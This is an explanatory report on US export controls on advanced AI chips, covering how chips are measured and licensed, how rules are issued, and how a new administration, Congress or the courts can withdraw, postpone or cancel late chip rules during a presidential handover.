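# Export controls on AI chips and changes of government: timing, reversal and unfinished rules

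## What are export controls on AI chips, and who can change them?

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep them out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Presidential appointees run the bureau and can tighten, loosen or repeal most chip controls by publishing a new rule. When a new president takes office, the new appointees inherit the existing controls and any rules their predecessors had not finished.

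AI developers need these chips to train models and then run them for users. Both tasks consist largely of one operation, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, repeated on a vast scale. Ordinary processors are too slow at it to be of much use. Specialised chips, many of them descended from the graphics processors in gaming computers, do it trillions of times a second, and large developers link thousands of them together in data centres. The resulting computing power is usually called "AI compute", or just "compute". The American company NVIDIA designs the best-known AI chips. Two of them, the H100 and the H200, still power some of the largest American AI data centres, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank).

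When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) widened the original controls, it argued that models trained on the restricted chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that the Chinese government wants the chips in order to overtake the United States and its allies militarily. Chips are also easier to control than finished AI models, because they are physical goods that a handful of companies make, while a model is a file that anyone holding it can copy.

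One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the controls would damage American industry while foreign products, some of them Chinese, filled the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that only one country imposes. But the H200 still outperformed every AI chip from a Chinese company on the market when the Trump administration cleared it for sale to China, according to a Bernstein Research estimate reported by the South China Morning Post.

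### One chip, one buyer, one license

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), Congress allows the president to regulate exports but requires that this be done primarily through the Commerce Department, as *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from Congress's auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that authority to write the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine what needs a license, for which destination and for which user. An export license is the bureau's permission for a particular sale. The EAR include a long list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and sort countries into groups with different levels of restriction.

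Suppose a distributor in California wants to sell 1,000 H200s to a cloud company whose headquarters and data centre are in Shanghai. The control list covers the H200 because of its computing power. China is in Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under a US arms embargo by the count in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Chips this powerful need a license to go there, so the distributor has to apply for one.

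BIS judges each licence application under the review policy it has attached to the item. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case" review, officials from BIS and other departments weigh the facts of the sale. The H200 moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. To qualify for case-by-case review, the distributor must certify that several conditions are met. The sale must not delay American customers' orders, and total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. The Shanghai company must screen its clients so that nobody under US restrictions rents time on the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test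 a sample in the United States before the chips are exported. BIS can still refuse an applicant who meets every condition.

If the Shanghai company instead wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, the presumption of denial would apply, because the more lenient policy covers only users located in China or Macau. A German company buying them for its own use in Germany would not need a license, because Germany is outside the country groups that the chip controls cover.

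Export controls can depend on who the buyer is as well as where it is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations to which exports need a license. In October 2023 it added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From then on foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, needed a license to supply these companies even with chips the companies had designed themselves.

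### Measuring a chip

Whether a chip needs a license turns mostly on one number, its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry customarily counts one multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number it multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions roughly comparable. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values.

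Anyone can do the sum for the H200 from published figures. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. That figure needs correcting, because a footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) adds that it applies "with sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. BIS counts only performance without that technique, and for the closely related H100 the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) puts speeds without sparsity at half the advertised ones. Halving 3,958 gives 1,979. Since NVIDIA's figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, the factor of 2 is in it, and only the bit length remains:

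1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures lead to the same place (989.5 × 16), and 15,832 is also the TPP that Bernstein Research gave for the chip.

In 2023 BIS set the main threshold for its strictest category at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200's TPP is about 3.3 times that. IFP puts the figure at "almost 10x", which seems to refer to a second threshold of 1,600. This lower threshold applies to chips with a high "performance density", meaning a lot of TPP for each square millimetre of silicon, and it covers small chips that fall below 4,800. The January 2026 rule added upper limits for case-by-case review, which is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a set speed.

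BIS also uses TPP to measure whole data centres. Its interim final rule on remote access has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers chips for data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed that threshold.

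### From draft to binding rule

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets a slow process for most American regulations. An agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, publishes a final rule that responds to them, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. ECRA exempts BIS from these requirements. BIS often issues an interim final rule instead, which takes effect immediately or very soon, while the public is still commenting. BIS may then revise the rule in response to the comments.

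The bureau defends this habit by arguing that warning helps the buyers it wants to stop. Some companies had complained that the October 2022 controls were too complex to absorb overnight, and asked for longer delays before such rules took effect. BIS agreed that delay reduces confusion, but said a six-month wait would have given Chinese firms time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The complaint about complexity had some merit, and BIS simplified the way it measured chips after receiving 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule. It also allowed 30 days before most of the 2023 revisions took effect.

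An export rule still passes through several stages, and different people can halt it at each.

| Stage | What happens | Who can stop the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Officials write the text, usually at BIS | The commerce secretary or the president |
| Review | Other departments and the White House comment on the draft | The president; in practice, also a department that refuses to agree |
| Public inspection | The Office of the Federal Register displays the signed text | The issuing agency, by withdrawing it before publication |
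| Publication | The text appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal | BIS, by publishing a delay or a repeal |
| Effective date | The rule becomes law | BIS, by a further rule; Congress, by legislation; a court |
| Compliance date | People must start obeying the rule | The same as after the effective date |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always write its own rules. When it released the remote access rule on 15 November 2026, its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff. Agencies rarely disclose this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the phrase as a sign that departments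 had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

The government reviews draft rules out of public view. BIS consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies must also submit every "significant" rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that circulates the draft among departments and can send it back. The order exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs from this step, but not rules on exports of civilian goods. BIS classed its January 2026 rule as significant. No department has a formal veto, but a determined one can delay a draft until the president, or someone acting for the president, settles the dispute.

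The later stages can go very fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the remote access rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and the Federal Register published it on 19 November, the day it took effect. Anyone could read the rule during those three days, but it was not yet binding. The wording can also change before publication. On an advance copy of a 2023 rule, BIS warned that the official version might contain revisions and that the Federal Register text would prevail. Agencies must also send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the Government Accountability Office before it can take effect.

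A rule's compliance date can fall months after its effective date. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before the Federal Register published it. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, and with some provisions until 15 January 2026. The remote access rule gives data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license.

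### Why the controls are rules and not statutes

Congress set the framework for export controls in 2018, when it passed ECRA as part of the yearly defence bill, and left the details to the executive branch. The act authorises the president to list controlled items, require licenses for them and take any other lawful step needed to carry it out. It sets no TPP threshold, so BIS could set one of 4,800 in 2023 and one of 21,000 in 2026 without a vote in Congress.

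There are good reasons for BIS, rather than Congress, to set these controls. Chip designs change every year or two, and companies design around fixed limits. NVIDIA, for example, made the H20, a weaker relative of the H100, specifically to comply with the export rules. A statute has to pass the House and the Senate and then be signed by the president or survive a veto, and the debate would give foreign buyers months of notice. But BIS can also remove these controls without a vote in Congress. The January 2026 rule relaxed the policy on the H200 through the same exemption from advance notice and comment that BIS uses to tighten controls, and it took effect on the day of publication.

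Some limits on what BIS can do without Congress are open to dispute. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to regulate remote access. Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the November 2026 rule under the 2018 act.

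### The handover calendar

American presidential elections take place every four years, on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November. The outgoing president keeps all the powers of the office until noon on 20 January, and there are 72 to 78 days between the election and that date. The new Congress takes office on 3 January, so for the last 17 days of the term the president faces a new Congress, whose majority may belong to the other party.

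The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028. If an agency followed the ordinary APA route and published a proposal the next day with a 60-day comment period, comments would close on 7 January 2029. Even if it answered them all overnight, the 30-day wait before the rule took effect would run into February, after the inauguration. An agency using this route therefore has to start well before the election. BIS does not have to use it, so once drafting and review are done, it can put an interim final rule into force in the last week of a presidency, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

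By custom, the commerce secretary and other senior appointees resign on inauguration day. The career staff at BIS stay, and they still have the draft rules they were working on.

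## What happens to a rule that is unfinished when a president leaves office?

A draft rule has no legal force, and a new administration can drop it without giving a reason. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) makes most rules harder to undo as they move towards publication and into force. To repeal a rule in force, an agency usually has to repeat the process that made it, with a proposal, public comments and a reasoned decision. Export controls have almost none of this protection, so BIS can cancel a finished chip control nearly as easily as a draft.

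| Stage on inauguration day | Most federal rules | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, at the agency or under White House review | The new administration can drop, rewrite or finish it | The same |
| Published proposal | The same, since a proposal binds nobody | The same, and BIS can issue a control without proposing it first |
| At the Office of the Federal Register, not yet on display | The agency can withdraw it by letter | The same |
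| On public inspection | The agency must seek public comment before withdrawing it, under a 2022 court ruling | BIS can withdraw it by letter |
| Published, not yet effective | The agency can usually postpone it briefly; a long delay or a repeal requires public comment | BIS can postpone or repeal it with a new rule that takes effect at once |
| Effective, compliance date still ahead | Moving the compliance date normally requires public comment, and so does repeal | BIS can do either with a new rule that takes effect at once |
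| Fully in force | Repeal requires public comment and reasons that satisfy a court | BIS can repeal it with a new rule that takes effect at once |

### The regulatory freeze

Since Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, new presidents have routinely told agencies to stop and review their predecessors' unfinished rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025). In these orders, called regulatory freezes, presidents typically tell agencies to send no new rules to the Federal Register, withdraw rules already sent but not yet published, and postpone published rules that have not yet taken effect.

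President Trump ordered the most recent regulatory freeze on 20 January 2025. *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025) barred agencies from proposing or issuing any rule until a department or agency head appointed or designated by the new president approved it. An acting head is enough, so the work does not have to wait for Senate confirmation. Agencies had to withdraw unpublished rules from the Office of the Federal Register immediately. For published rules that had not taken effect, they only had to "consider postponing" the effective date for 60 days and consider asking for comments in the meantime. Rules that raised no serious question could then go ahead.

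The 2017 freeze directed agencies to "temporarily postpone" such rules. The 2025 wording was softer, possibly because agencies had since had trouble defending postponements in court.

The order defined "rule" broadly enough to include proposals, requests for information and guidance documents. A proposal can therefore go without action for a whole presidency, or pass from one to the next. For example, a rule on identifying cloud companies' foreign customers was still a proposal when President Biden left office.

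The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that supervises rulemaking, sent agencies detailed instructions on the same day. In *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze*, acting director Vaeth (2025) also asked agencies to withdraw every rule then under White House review, so that only drafts the new leadership had seen would go through. Vaeth explained how to request exemptions, including for urgent national security matters, so a new administration that likes a late chip control does not have to freeze it.

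The order's postponement clause, as Vaeth explained it to agencies, applied only to rules that had been published but had not yet taken effect. It therefore did not cover the AI Diffusion Rule, which was already in effect although exporters did not yet have to comply with it. An outgoing agency can avoid this clause by giving a rule an early effective date and a late compliance date. However, Trump reserved the right to extend the order to earlier actions that frustrated its purpose.

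A freeze is also only an instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president cannot waive public comment by memorandum where the APA requires it, so the order directed agencies to act "consistent with applicable law".

### Withdrawing, postponing and repealing an ordinary rule

The leading case on withdrawal concerns a rule to protect show horses. Some trainers injure horses' legs to produce a high-stepping walk, and in 2016 the Department of Agriculture proposed stricter inspections to stop them. The proposal received more than 130,000 comments. The department posted the signed final rule on its website on 11 January 2017, and the Office of the Federal Register put it on public inspection on 19 January, with publication due on 24 January. President Trump took office on 20 January and froze pending rules, and the department withdrew the rule on 23 January.

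The Humane Society, an animal welfare charity, sued and lost in the trial court, where the judge held that a rule becomes final only on publication. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court for Washington that hears many of the challenges to federal rules, reversed that decision by two votes to one in *Humane Society of the United States v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2022).

The APA requires notice and comment before an agency repeals a "rule", so the majority had to decide when a document becomes one. They relied on the Federal Register Act of 1935, under which a document on public inspection already counts as legal notice to everyone it affects, and the government can hold the public to it from then on. Publication only creates a presumption that the agency issued the document properly. On this reasoning, the rule existed from 19 January, and the department had repealed it without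 notice and comment.

Judge Neomi Rao dissented. She called public inspection a "mere ministerial moment on the way to publication" and said that agencies under presidents of both parties had withdrawn rules at that point for decades. She also thought the court had already settled the matter in a 1996 case, when it let the Interior Department withdraw a document that the Federal Register had not yet published. The majority answered that Interior had withdrawn that document before public inspection, while the Federal Register office was still processing it in confidence, so the judges in that case had no reason to consider later withdrawals.

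An agency can therefore still withdraw a rule freely during confidential processing, but after that it needs public comment or a legal exemption. However, the Humane Society did not win its case until July 2022, five and a half years after the withdrawal, and the department did not have to apply the rule in the meantime. Even after this ruling, Vaeth instructed agencies in 2025 to withdraw rules that were already on public inspection. He mentioned the horse case only in a footnote that referred questions to OMB's lawyers.

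Postponing a published rule raises a similar problem, because an agency that delays a rule for long enough has in effect repealed it. Courts have therefore treated a delay as an amendment, which normally requires notice and comment. In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), the D.C. Circuit considered a 90-day pause that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had placed on the compliance deadlines in a rule on methane emissions. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act allowed the pause while it reconsidered the rule, but the court found the pause unauthorised.

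Short delays usually go through even without a comment period. In January 2017 the EPA postponed the effective dates of 30 rules by 60 days without asking for comments, relying on the APA's exception for "good cause". It argued that the rules were about to take effect and that a comment period would use up most of the delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency may also postpone a rule under section 705 of the APA while a lawsuit against the rule is pending, if "justice so requires". Trial courts have generally allowed this only for rules that have not yet taken effect.

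Once a rule is in force, the agency normally has to go through the whole APA process again to repeal it, and may then have to defend its reasons in court. An agency can change a rule because a new president has a different policy, but it has to explain the change, address earlier factual findings that conflict with it, and consider those who made serious commitments in reliance on the old rule, such as a company that built a factory to meet a standard.

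### Why a chip control is easier to cancel

Congress removed nearly all of these obstacles for export controls in section 1762 of ECRA, the 2018 statute that authorizes them. The section, now in the U.S. Code as *Administrative procedure* (2024), mostly lists APA provisions that do not apply to work under the act. These include section 553, which requires notice and comment and a 30-day wait, and sections 701 to 706, which allow people to sue agencies and courts to strike down rules as arbitrary. The only exceptions concern penalties.

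BIS has no duty under the APA to seek comment before repealing a rule, and this affects every stage in the table. The horse-inspection ruling rests on that duty, so BIS should be able to withdraw a chip control from public inspection. It also doesn't need the "good cause" exception to postpone one. Even if BIS invited comments on a control and spent a year answering them, its next leadership can repeal the control without inviting any.

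The older export law, in the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, contained the same exemption, but Congress added that it wanted new controls to be published as proposals, open to comment, "to the extent practicable". Section 1762 has no such clause. It does require the president to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees in advance of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain the reasons for it, but the committees cannot block the change.

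In November 2026, BIS used only a notice to postpone its Affiliates Rule again. The rule, issued in September 2025, extends Entity List restrictions to companies that are at least 50% owned by listed parties. Its suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS moved the date to 10 January 2027, citing section 1762, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports. BIS did not consider the comments it had received on the rule when it extended the suspension. An agency without the section 1762 exemption could not safely have postponed a rule for a second year running in this way.

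White House review under Executive Order 12866 can still slow a repeal, because a department that supports the control can argue for keeping it before BIS publishes anything. If BIS has already published the control, the old text stays in the regulations until BIS publishes the repeal.

### Which lawsuits remain

Section 1762 rules out the usual lawsuit, but courts disagree about how much judicial review is left. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued after the State Department took computer files for 3D-printing guns off its list of military items and BIS issued its own rule to regulate them. They thought the new regime would let the files spread. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the case dismissed. The judges explained that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent,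 which the APA gives for most challenges to agency action. Because ECRA exempts BIS rules from that part of the APA, the court called them "in effect, judicially unreviewable".

A year later, the D.C. Circuit left a narrow opening in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx had twice paid BIS, first $370,000 and then $500,000, to settle accusations that it had carried goods to forbidden recipients. It then sued over BIS's view that a carrier can be liable for helping a violation without knowing about it. The court agreed that FedEx could not use the APA. But ECRA does not rule out every kind of court review, so FedEx could still argue that BIS had acted *ultra vires*, meaning wholly outside the powers Congress gave it.

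That argument almost never works. The challenger must show that the agency broke a clear and specific command in the statute, not just that it made an ordinary legal mistake. The court ruled against FedEx and called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", after the desperate last throw in American football.

Constitutional claims also remain available in principle. FedEx argued that BIS had violated its right to due process, but the trial judge asked only whether the government had a rational basis for its policy and found that it did. FedEx did not appeal that point. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company used a similar mix of arguments to challenge its place on the Entity List, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing while the case continued.

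Under these cases, anyone who wants to stop a new administration from repealing a chip control has very few legal grounds. In ECRA, Congress gave BIS broad aims, such as protecting national security, but did not order it to require a license for any particular chip, so a repeal would not violate a specific command. A supporter of the control would also struggle to show that the repeal violated constitutional rights, since nobody has an obvious right to have the government restrict someone else's exports.

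Export control rules may have a second exemption from the APA, which excludes rules on foreign affairs. In March 2025 the State Department issued a notice that classed trade matters as foreign affairs. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide for themselves whether that was correct. A former official quoted in the article said the notice hardly mattered for export controls because ECRA already exempted them.

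### How Congress can cancel a recent rule

The Congressional Review Act (CRA), passed in 1996, gives Congress a fast way to overturn new rules. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS from certain provisions, but the CRA is not one of them. In May 2026, GAO applied the CRA to the announcement that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

The process starts when an agency sends a rule to Congress and GAO, which it must do before the rule can take effect. A "major" rule, broadly one that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, normally also has to wait 60 days unless the agency has good cause to skip the wait. Otherwise, the agency has to publish a major rule by about 21 November for it to take effect before the inauguration.

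Once Congress has received the rule and the Federal Register has published it, three clocks start together, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) sets out:

- For 60 calendar days, not counting long recesses, members of either house can introduce a resolution disapproving the rule.
- After 20 calendar days, 30 senators can sign a petition to take the resolution out of a committee that is sitting on it.
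- For 60 days on which the Senate is in session, a simple majority there can bring the resolution to a final vote, without the 60 votes that most bills need in practice to end debate.

The president must then sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Presidents hardly ever agree to overturn rules that their own appointees have just written, so the CRA is nearly useless for most of a presidential term. After a change of party, the new president has no reason to veto. Of the first 20 rules that Congress overturned under the act, 18 came from a previous administration.

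The act also has a "lookback", which stops an administration from avoiding review by submitting a rule late in a session of Congress. If an agency submits a rule when fewer than 60 working days remain in the session in either house, the periods for introducing resolutions and using the Senate fast track start again in the next session, on the 15th day that each house meets. The cut-off is hard to know in advance because it depends on how many days Congress sits before it adjourns. In July 2024 the Congressional Research Service estimated that it would fall on 1 August. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *CRA Window Exploratory Dashboard*, the date was 16 August. For the 2025 handover, the service expected that members could introduce resolutions until late March and that the Senate could use the fast track until late May or early June.

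Congress can also overturn a rule that an agency never submitted to it. If the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later decides that a document was a rule, the time limits for overturning it start when the Congressional Record, the daily account of debates in Congress, prints the decision. Congress overturned a 2013 bulletin on car loans this way in 2018, and used the method far more often in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026).

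When a resolution under the Congressional Review Act becomes law, the government must treat the rule as if it had never been in effect. The agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same form" unless a new law allows it. For chip controls, this bar matters more than the speed of the process. Going through Congress saves a new administration a year or more of notice and comment when it wants to repeal an ordinary rule. BIS can repeal a control on its own within days, so the administration would gain only the bar, which would also restrict it if it later wanted to bring back something similar. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists 43 rules that Congress had overturned by the end of April 2026, none of them an export control.

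Congress can also use the CRA to block the repeal of a control, because a repeal is itself a rule. If Congress disapproved the repeal, the old control would stand, and BIS could not issue a substantially similar repeal. But the resolution would go for signature or veto to the president whose appointees had just repealed the control.

Congress can always overturn a rule by passing an ordinary law, or refuse to fund the rule's enforcement. In the 2023–24 Congress, the House also passed a bill that would have stopped agencies, with a few exceptions, from issuing significant rules between the election and the inauguration when the president was leaving office.

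### Three chip rules on 20 January 2029

Suppose a new president from the other party takes office on Saturday, 20 January 2029, and signs a regulatory freeze that afternoon with the same wording as in 2025. The new president thinks chip controls have gone too far, and BIS has three of them to deal with.

The first rule would halve the computing power at which a chip needs a license, and it is still under review at the White House. BIS withdraws it on Monday, and an appointee reads the draft and puts it away. The public may never see the text. There is nothing for a court to review or for Congress to disapprove. If the appointee liked the idea, BIS could send the draft back for review that week, and the career staff who wrote it would still be there to help.

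The second rule would require exporters to report when a customer resells their chips. It went on public inspection on Friday 19 January, and the Office of the Federal Register plans to publish it on Tuesday 23 January, when it would take effect. The new administration has until noon on Monday to withdraw it, because the office accepts withdrawal letters until noon on the business day before publication. Under D.C. Circuit precedent, an agency generally can't withdraw a rule after public inspection without notice and comment, but BIS can rely on section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts its export control rules from that requirement.

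A new president could easily miss the deadline. If the office had planned to publish on Monday 22 January, the deadline would have been noon on Friday, a day before the new president took office. The rule would then have come into force on Monday morning, and BIS would have needed to publish a second rule to repeal it. BIS can do that with little trouble, but most agencies would need months.

The third rule requires a license for chips going to 20 more countries. It took effect on 18 December 2028, so the freeze does not apply to it. Exporters will have to comply from 15 May 2029 unless the rule is changed or delayed before then.

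An ordinary agency that wanted to repeal such a rule before 15 May would have to publish the final repeal by 15 April, because of the 30-day wait. If it allowed 30 days for comments, it would have to publish the proposal by 16 March and would have no time to read the comments. BIS could publish a repeal on 14 May, effective the same day, after notifying the two committees. It could also postpone the compliance date and decide later whether to repeal the rule.

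Congress could also overturn the rule. BIS submitted it in December, inside the lookback period, so the review periods would restart in the new Congress. If the calendar resembled that of 2025, the Senate could still use the fast-track procedure when the compliance date arrived. The new president might prefer this route to keep a later administration from reviving the rule, but it would take up Senate floor time in the busiest months of a presidency.

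In the meantime the rule remains law. A chip exporter with customers in one of the 20 countries has to decide that winter whether to start applying for licenses it may never need.

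## How often do late rules survive in general?

Most late rules seem to survive a change of president. A new administration can stop unfinished rules, but repealing a rule already in force takes most agencies a long time, and many late rules are too routine to be worth the effort. Nearly all the research covers rules that must go through public comment, so it applies only partly to chip controls.

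### The rush after the election

Critics call late rules "midnight rules", after the "midnight judges" whom President John Adams appointed in his last months in office. The phrase caught on when Jimmy Carter's agencies published more than 10,000 pages of new rules between the 1980 election and Ronald Reagan's inauguration.

In 2008, Antony Davies and Veronique de Rugy of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, measured the rush of late rules by counting pages of the Federal Register. They found 17% more pages on average in the three months after a presidential election, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure (ACUS 2012). Page counts are a crude measure because the Register also prints notices and proposals, and a long rule isn't necessarily important.

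Other measures show bigger jumps. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, calculated in *Midnight Rulemaking* (2020) that regulatory activity nearly tripled after the 2016 election compared with the months before. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Obama administration regulated at about the usual pace for a president's final year until that election, then set a record for December and finished the year with a record number of major rules.

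Under President Biden, rulemaking peaked before the election. Agencies issued more significant rules in April 2024 than in any other month in George Washington University's data, which go back to the Reagan administration. They were trying to get ahead of the lookback period under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), which by the earliest estimate would begin on 22 May. Sarah Hay and Zoey Xie of the university described this in a January 2025 Federal News Network interview, *How much of Biden's regulatory agenda will survive under Trump?*

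For the December and January after the election, agencies had planned 53 actions that would each affect the economy by $200 million or more a year. They had published 25 of them by the time Trump took office. Of the 35 planned final rules, 19 were still unfinished, and the new administration could drop them.

### Hurry or strategy?

For *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (2008), Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor then at Berkeley, assembled 20 years of the reports that agencies file twice a year on the rules they are working on. She found that presidents usually started fewer notice-and-comment rules in their first year than in later ones. These slow starts help explain why rules pile up at the end of a presidency. She also found that some agencies withdrew more proposals after Congress changed hands than after a new president arrived, and concluded that the president alone could not account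 for the cycles.

ACUS commissioned a report on late rules from Jack Beermann, a law professor at Boston University. Beermann's *Midnight Rules* (2012) attributed "the overwhelming majority" of late rulemaking (a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service) to agencies hurrying to finish tasks that the transition would otherwise have delayed or derailed. In a draft recommendation based on his study, ACUS mentioned only isolated cases in which an administration might have timed a rule to avoid accountability or to extend its policies past its term. In *'Midnight Rules' Take Years to Cross the Finish Line*, Public Citizen, a consumer group that generally favours regulation, similarly described most of the rules in dispute in 2016 as being near the end of a very long process.

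Jerry Brito and Veronique de Rugy (2009) argue in *Midnight Regulations and Regulatory Review* that a late rule is an effective way to extend a president's influence beyond the term, because overturning it is politically very damaging for a successor. Writing about the horse-inspection ruling in *Are Rules Effective Before Publication?*, Beermann repeated that most late rules are routine but added that some are meant to carry the old agenda forward and use up the new administration's resources. The two accounts are compatible if these strategic rules are a small and controversial minority.

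Career officials may have their own reasons to hurry or stall. In her 2019 book *Bending the Rules*, the political scientist Rachel Potter argues that agencies use procedure and timing to protect the rules they want. *In the Midnight Hour* (Balla, Carrigan and colleagues, 2025) applies her argument to agencies' political leanings. On this account, a liberal-leaning agency has an incentive to finish a Democratic president's rules quickly and delay a Republican's, and a conservative agency has the opposite incentive. The paper's data partly support this. When an agency's leanings matched the president's party, the odds that it held a public hearing, which takes time, were about half as high, but its comment periods were no shorter.

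*Hiding in Plain Sight?* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2009) found little systematic evidence that agencies hide unpopular decisions by announcing them on holidays and weekends.

### What successors do with late rules

*Regulation in Transition* (Davis Noll and Revesz, 2019) finds that regulatory freezes work well against proposed rules but have affected only a small fraction of each outgoing administration's rules. A rule that a new president delays can still survive. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration moved to block 90 final rules from the Clinton years that had not yet taken effect. One of them set a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, and the EPA suspended it but later approved it.

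Davis Noll and Revesz, law scholars at New York University, give two practical reasons, besides the legal hurdles, why agencies repeal few rules that are already in force. Repealing a rule takes so much staff time that an agency can attempt only a few repeals at once. And companies have often already bought the equipment the rule requires, so a repeal would give up the benefits without recovering the cost.

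The CRA lets a new president and Congress avoid these difficulties, and it leaves a clear record, because each cancellation is a law.

| New president | Rules cancelled | Details |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 1 | A Clinton rule on ergonomics, meant to prevent workplace injuries |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 0 | Democrats controlled Congress but chose not to use the act |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 14 | Members targeted 34 rules. Congress also cancelled two consumer-finance measures in 2017–18, one of them from Trump's own first year |
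| Joe Biden, 2021 | 3 | Members targeted 6 rules |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 22 | 13 went through the usual lookback, and 9 did not |

That makes 42 cancellations by the end of 2025, of which Trump signed 38, by the count of Ballotpedia (2025).

Senate time limits how many rules Congress can cancel. Each resolution can take up to ten hours of debate, in the same months when senators have to confirm the new cabinet. Democrats have also worried that the ban on reissuing a similar rule would restrict their own rulemaking later. In January 2021 the Biden White House listed 104 environmental rules to revisit. Of these, 47 were recent enough for Congress to cancel, but Congress cancelled one environmental rule that year.

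The 2025 total is less reliable than the others because nine of the 22 cancellations concerned actions that agencies had never treated as rules. Six were plans for managing federal land, and three were waivers that let California set its own vehicle emission standards. The Senate parliamentarian and GAO had both concluded that the waivers were not rules. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled against the EPA's moves to open the waivers to cancellation, as Goldberg (2026) reported in *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves*.

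Congress cancels few of the rules that agencies issue late. The Regulatory Review counted more than 100 major rules that the Biden administration issued in the lookback period, excluding those required by consent decrees. Congress cancelled two of them. It also cancelled five rules that agencies had issued under court deadlines won by advocacy groups, leaving those groups with no rule and a ban on similar ones.

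The 2% cancellation rate probably understates the risk for late rules in general. Revesz, who co-wrote the article, ran the White House office that reviewed these rules from 2023 until the handover, and that office had weighed the risk of cancellation before approving each one. The administration had also finished its most contentious environmental rules before the period began. Even if Congress leaves a rule in place, a court can strike it down or it can be repealed later.

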